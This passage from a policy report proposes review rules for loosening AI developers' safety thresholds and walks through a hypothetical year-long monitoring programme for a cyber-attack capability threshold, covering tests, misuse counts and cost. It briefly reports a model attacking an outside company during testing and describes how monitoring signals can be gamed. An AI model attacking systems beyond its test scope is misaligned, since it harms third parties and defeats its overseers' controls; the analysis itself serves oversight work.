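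The developer would also apply the old and new rules to the same models. Suppose the old rule places models B and C above the threshold and the new one places only C above it. B would lose its stricter safeguards under the new rule, so the developer has to explain why B is safe without them. If the developer is about to release B, the old rule should apply to B until the review ends, so that the developer can't immediately benefit from a convenient revision.

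This comparison would miss some changes, because deleting a threshold that no existing model has reached changes no result. It could have missed the removal of Anthropic's unconditional pause, since no model was triggering the pause. The developer should therefore include a few hypothetical cases, such as a model that crosses the threshold while its safeguards are six months from completion.

Anthropic's rules for outside review of its risk reports are a useful starting point. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and reasons to be candid. They see nearly everything the company removes from the public version, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it has followed its policy, but a company can pass such a review even if it has just loosened the policy. Reviewers like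 those for the risk reports should therefore examine any loosening before it takes effect.

### Would such rules freeze bad thresholds?

Developers could object that they wrote their first thresholds with little evidence, and that making those thresholds hard to relax would preserve early mistakes. Anthropic has had to correct several of its own early mistakes, including its three-month testing deadline and a rule that testers use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation. New methods could make that 1% figure obsolete.

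The proposed rules would probably have allowed both corrections. Anthropic could have cited the gaps in its rushed tests and run the old and new methods on the same model. Changing the self-replication threshold would have required more evidence, such as trials in which models with that ability failed to cause serious harm under realistic conditions. A 30-day review would have delayed each change.

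The rules also would not have blocked version 3.0. A developer may decide to accept more risk because its rivals won't stop, and no experimental result can rule out that choice. But Anthropic would have had to list all 86 material changes, including the removal of the list that covered cyber operations, and label the end of the unconditional pause as a new tolerance for harm.

Reviewers could manage the work if the strictest rules applied only to thresholds. The twelve revisions that Zhu traced contain 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, an average of about six per revision, and some of those were additions or strengthenings. If reviewers had to check every weakened commitment of any kind, they would have about 19 per revision, and a reviewer with 30 days might miss the important ones.

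The objection is stronger where evidence is slow and expensive to gather. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, and a laboratory trial that might justify relaxing that classification could take more than a year. In the meantime, researchers would face restrictions that may be unnecessary. A developer could reduce that burden by relaxing the rules first for vetted laboratories, which requires less evidence than relaxing them for everyone.

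Strict rules for relaxation could also encourage developers to write vague thresholds, which they can loosen by reinterpreting the words. Some developers are already moving toward vaguer thresholds. In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark, with a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable. The proposed rules would cover that edit because it removes a number from an existing framework, but they couldn't stop a new developer from publishing a framework without numbers. Only a minimum standard from a regulator or an industry body could do that.

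## What would a monitoring programme look like for one threshold?

The programme below is a proposal, illustrated with one cyber threshold at a hypothetical developer over one year. No developer is known to run all of it, but hospitals, testing bodies and AI companies already run many of its parts.

The radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, comes close to having such a programme. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department's staff monitor 17 AI programs they built, which run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails technicians about breakdowns every day, staff compare usage with control limits every week, and a committee requires a review of each program every year. Twice, a program's weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to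 the program. In the other, staff learned that a different program already did the job, and they retired the old one.

METR re-tests older models, Google sets alert thresholds below its main ones, and Anthropic publishes a risk report at least every six months. Rules for acting on changes outside the laboratory are rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer's framework 10% for monitoring the outside world. The framework listed unexpected use after release as a key risk but set no level at which the developer would respond.

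### The starting record

*Compliance-by-Design*, a viewpoint article on medical AI, recommends writing the monitoring plan before release, including the baseline, the alarm limits, the people responsible and the conditions for withdrawing the product. The invented developer writes such a plan in January. The threshold it covers is a model's ability to break into a mid-sized company's network without human help. If a model crosses that threshold, only customers who pass identity checks may use it for hacking-related work, and filters block such requests from everyone else.

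The developer will tolerate up to $100 million a year of added damage from any one model. It estimates that criminals would make 5,000 attempts a year with a model that lacked the stricter safeguards, and that each success would cost $1 million. A 2% success rate would therefore reach the limit:

5,000 × 2% × $1 million = $100 million

Testers can't attack real companies, so their main test is 100 attacks on practice networks that have no defenders. In earlier exercises, models succeeded about a tenth as often when the practice networks had defenders. The developer therefore sets the cut-off on the main test at 20%.

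| Assumption | Evidence in January | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals would make 5,000 attempts a year | 10 confirmed cases a month, and a guess that investigators find one in 40 | A lasting change in cases with the same investigative effort |
| Models succeed a tenth as often against defenders | Exercises with two older models | A model that does much better or worse |
| Each success costs $1 million | Insurance claims | Average claims under $500,000 or over $2 million |
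| 2 million tokens per attempt bring out a model's full ability | The developer's usual test settings | Scores that rise with a larger budget |
| Companies take about 30 days to install a patch | Scans of internet-facing systems | A median under 20 days or over 40 |

Anterola and colleagues require an indicator test to leave room for higher scores, be closely related to the danger, and have been repeated by independent groups. In July, they rejected the hacking benchmark Cybench because models already solved about 93% of it. They also want testers to set the number of runs in advance, since two successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. With 20 successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to 13% to 29%.

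One named person owns the record and can tighten safeguards immediately. A dashboard can flag a problem, but it can't provide the staff time or authority to fix it, as *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) explains. At the US hospital group UW Health, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to the template for AI-written notes. Monitoring caught the fall, and staff redesigned the template and retrained its users.

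### Six signals

| Signal | Source | Frequency | Alarm limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test result | 100 practice attacks | Every new version, including unfinished ones | 20%, or 80% for saturation | Apply stricter safeguards; above 80%, also start replacing the test |
| Older model re-tested | Frozen copy of the current flagship model | Every change of method, and quarterly | A rise of 15 points | Re-test every model on sale |
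| Confirmed misuse | Investigators' files, by date of attack | Monthly, after two months for confirmation | A cumulative excess above 8, or a month with no cases | Re-estimate attempts |
| Price and tools | Computing cost per successful practice attack; new agent tools | Monthly | Half the cost at the last review, or a tool that runs attacks unattended | Recalculate harm; tighten temporarily if it could pass the limit |
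| Patching speed | Scans of internet-facing systems | Monthly | A median under 20 days or over 40 | Repeat the exercise against defenders |
| Registered forecasts | Staff forecasts held by an outside reviewer | Quarterly | An average squared error above 0.25 | Bring the next review forward |

The misuse alarm uses the cumulative-sum chart described earlier, with an allowance of one case a month. A month with no cases also sets off the alarm, because it probably means reporting has broken down or attackers have learned to hide. The forecast limit of 0.25 is the error a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

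The developer measures price by dividing the computing cost of all attempts by the number of successes, as the security firm Irregular proposed. Tracking tools is also feasible, since AISI has analysed 177,000 AI agent tools to learn what agents are used for.

When an alarm shows that an assumption may be false, any safety rating that depends on it lapses until the developer has checked the assumption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for outside audits, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment.

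### February: a better test raises an old score

In January, the developer's flagship model scores 5% on the main test. In February, testers raise the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and a frozen copy of the same model scores 30%. The 25-point rise sets off the alarm for the older model.

These figures come from an illustration in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which warns that a score of 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also measured a similar effect in *More compute, more capability*, where a model with 2.5 million tokens could do 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could do 80% of those that take about four hours.

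The link between the capability and the test failed because the model could do more than it showed on the small budget. A criminal could easily afford the larger budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive run.

Before deciding on a correction, the developer checks whether the cut-off still marks the right level of ability. It runs the flagship 100 times against defended networks with the larger budget, and three attacks succeed, as the one-tenth rule predicts. The developer therefore corrects the testing method and leaves the cut-off at 20%. The flagship is now above the threshold. A cheaper model, re-tested the same way, scores 14% and stays below it.

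The developer temporarily limits hacking-related use of the flagship to customers whose identity it has already checked. When the exercise ends two weeks later, the developer makes that limit permanent and adds the filters. It publishes both scores with their budgets and admits that it sold the flagship for ten months with weaker safeguards than it intended.

The developer also keeps running the test with the small budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI caps tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, although it knows the cap understates what models can do. Safety decisions therefore need the large budget. Using only the small budget can also make trends misleading, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than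 at 2.5 million.

### June: more attacks with the same models

In June, the developer halves the price of its cheaper model, and an outsider releases a free tool that lets the model run dozens of attacks unattended. Testers run the model with the tool on the practice networks, and it still scores 14%.

The price alarm goes off at the monthly check on 30 June because the computing cost of a successful practice attack has fallen from $50 to $25. Price alone probably deterred few criminals even before the drop, because at a success rate of 1.4% against defended companies, a break-in needed only about $500 of computing. The labour the tool saves is more worrying than the lower price. The owner doesn't yet know whether attempts have risen, but temporarily limits how many sessions each account can run at once and blocks traffic that looks like the tool's.

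By the end of August, investigators have confirmed 20 attacks that took place in June, against an expected 10. Subtracting the allowance of 1 leaves an excess of 9, which is above the limit of 8. Investigators worked the usual hours and ordinary use barely grew, so the owner doubles the estimate to 10,000 attempts a year.

This time, the link between capability and harm no longer holds. The cheaper model's estimated harm has risen from $70 million to $140 million a year, though its ability is the same. Patching speed has hardly changed, so better defence hasn't offset the extra attempts. With 10,000 attempts, a 1% success rate reaches the $100 million limit, so the developer re-maps test scores to risk and lowers the cut-off on the main test from 20% to 10%. The cheaper model now scores above it and needs the stricter safeguards.

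The developer publishes the old and new cut-offs and the misuse count. It labels the change as a new estimate, because the level of harm it tolerates is the same. It also shows users a notice, like the banner that Davis and colleagues describe on the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator after an update. It shares the method for detecting the tool only with reviewers and other developers, because publishing it would help attackers avoid detection. Jackson and colleagues report support for this kind of tiered disclosure among experts at their workshop.

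### October: a new model solves the main test

In October, the developer's next flagship solves 98 of the 100 practice attacks before release. The saturated test still correctly places the model above the 10% cut-off, but it no longer shows how dangerous the model is. The one-tenth rule predicts a success rate of 9.8% against defended networks, but in the exercise 40 of 100 attacks succeed. At 10,000 attempts a year, that raises the estimated harm to $4 billion, from the $980 million implied by the rule.

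AISI ran into the same limit with real models. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, even with the small budget, so AISI couldn't tell from the suite how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

The forecast alarm goes off too. In January, staff had given chances of 10%, 20% and 25% to three results that have now happened. The average squared error is 0.67, far above the limit of 0.25. If the results were independent, those forecasts would imply only a 0.5% chance of all three happening. But a single unexpectedly strong model produced them all, so they are closer to one surprise than three. AISI's estimates also changed quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models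 it reported on beat both trends.

The link between capability and test has failed again, so the developer replaces the test with 300 attacks on defended networks. The limit is already stated as a 1% success rate against defenders, so it needs no conversion to a test score. A model counts as below the threshold only if all 300 attacks fail, which is enough to rule out a 1% success rate by the 3/n rule given earlier. The developer labels the change as a tightening because this requirement is strict: a model with a true success rate of 0.5% would still succeed at least once 78% of the time. The two older models also take the new test and succeed eight and four times, so both stay above the threshold.

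Until the safeguards are ready, the developer delays the release and lets only a small team use the model, on an isolated network. The developer publishes the reason for retiring the test and the older models' results on both tests, but keeps the new attacks secret to keep them out of later models' training data.

Testing unfinished versions gives the developer more time to prepare. According to Anterola and colleagues, AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

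### Staff, cost and access

Hospitals offer only a rough guide to cost. Wang and Wang found no cost estimate from one hospital that could be applied to another. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. At that rate, auditing three models every quarter would take about 690 hours a year, less than half of one person's time. The hypothetical developer needs more staff because its testers also build new practice attacks and its opponents adapt. A reasonable team would be four people: the owner, two testers and an analyst who tracks misuse, prices and patching.

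Test runs cost less than outside services. Testing three models with 100 attacks each, four times a year, would cost about $12,000 at AISI's average cost and under $72,000 at its maximum. The tender *Cyber Threat Intelligence support services*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), budgets up to €1.4 million over four years, or €350,000 a year, for expert monitoring and data collection. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records that the UK government paid about £64,000 for an outside review of AISI's methods.

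If each employee costs $400,000 a year, which is a guess, the programme costs a little over $2 million a year. That excludes the misuse investigators, the practice networks and the safeguards themselves, and the true figure could easily be double. Most of the work could be reused for a second cyber threshold, but little of it could be reused for a biological one.

Outside reviewers would need the frozen models, unfiltered versions of them, and the misuse files. Anterola and colleagues add measurements that only a developer can supply, including how often its identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers get past its monitoring, and how many accounts criminals take over. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

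### Without a large budget or inside data

A small developer that confirms one misuse case a month would take a long time to detect a doubling in that rate. Ten such developers could combine their counts and have as many cases as the invented company. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* simulated a similar arrangement for radiology AI at two NHS sites. Each site kept its own patient data, while a central service tracked how the AI behaved at both. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool monitoring through existing health-data exchanges.

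A small developer can also name an owner, keep a frozen older model, and test each release with a large budget. At AISI's average cost per run, one hundred runs would come to about $1,000.

A regulator without internal data can monitor every signal except confirmed misuse, and public incident databases are a weak substitute for that. It can pay for access to released models and run its own test, though safeguards may lower the scores. It can also track prices, new tools and patching, and register its own forecasts. It would have detected the June change, but not October's new model, which was still unreleased.

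Government bodies already pay for this kind of work. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes a six-part, €9.08 million tender that covers risk modelling, test tools and continuing risk monitoring, with one part on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has an operating budget of $15 million. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI-readiness work the government has given it. Monitoring one threshold would take a small share of such budgets, but these agencies also have to cover many other dangers.

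### Where the programme could fail

**Too many alarms** could exhaust the staff. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* estimates that each year a clinic with 600 patients using conventional implanted heart monitors receives 5,078 alerts that need no action. Reviewing them takes 956 hours and costs about $50,000. A monitor with AI filtering reduced the alerts by 58.5%.

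The invented programme would have far fewer alarms. Its misuse chart would give a false alarm about once in three years. The price alarm would go off more often. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated for general benchmarks, they would halve nearly four times a year. Most of those alarms should lead to a day's recalculation rather than new restrictions. Staff also have to ask why an alarm went off before they change anything. At the Mayo Clinic, one sudden peak in usage came from a new user who was clicking on the wrong program's results.

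**The developer can game several signals.** It could employ fewer investigators, register only easy forecasts, or train a model to refuse the practice attacks. Publishing investigators' hours and letting outsiders choose the forecast questions and test attacks would make this harder. Patching speed and rivals' prices are harder to game because outsiders can measure them. Reviewers also have conflicts of interest, and experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and audit it.

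None of this stops a determined developer from hiding files. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. Only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company, and they say the top two aren't yet feasible.

**The numbers look more precise than they are.** Three successes in 100 attacks are consistent with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%. So even if the other assumptions were right, the flagship's estimated harm in February could have been from $31 million to $426 million a year. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail to a risk model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

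The developer should publish these ranges and check whether its decision depends on where the true figure falls within them. In February it did, because the range included the $100 million limit, and the developer chose to be cautious. By October the range was $3 billion to $5 billion, so the decision didn't require a precise figure. Even the low end would have fallen under the limit only if criminals had made fewer than about 330 attempts a year, rather than 10,000.

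**Harm could come by a route that no signal covers.** A model could attack an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. Someone could steal the model's weights, or criminals could switch to another developer's open model. An attack on a water supply could kill people but do little financial damage. Jackson and colleagues note that risk models usually cover only some possible scenarios, so many of their estimates are effectively lower bounds.

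The developer can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by taking confidential reports from staff and customers and by paying outsiders each year to look for missing routes. If it finds no change in the six signals during a quarter, it should report that, and should not claim that its models are safe.

### Evidence that it does not work

The clearest evidence that the programme had failed would be serious harm from a model rated below the threshold, with no earlier alarm. One such case might reveal a single missing route, but several would discredit the programme. An alarm can also come too late. KFF Health News describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that reminded doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. A routine check found that its predictions had worsened during the pandemic, but by then it had failed hundreds of times to prompt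 a conversation.

An outside reviewer could test the programme without waiting for real harm by secretly planting changes, such as invented misuse cases or a frozen model with better tools, and recording how long the staff take to notice. A simple review every six months would find a change after three months on average, if it found it at all. If the programme is no faster and misses as many changes, the developer should drop it and spend the money on better half-yearly reviews.

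Two teams could also receive the same alarms and independently choose corrections. If they often disagreed about which link had failed, the programme would be collecting data without guiding decisions. Researchers could try this now with records from 2025 and 2026, revealing them one month at a time to see whether the alarms would have come before developers changed their safeguards.
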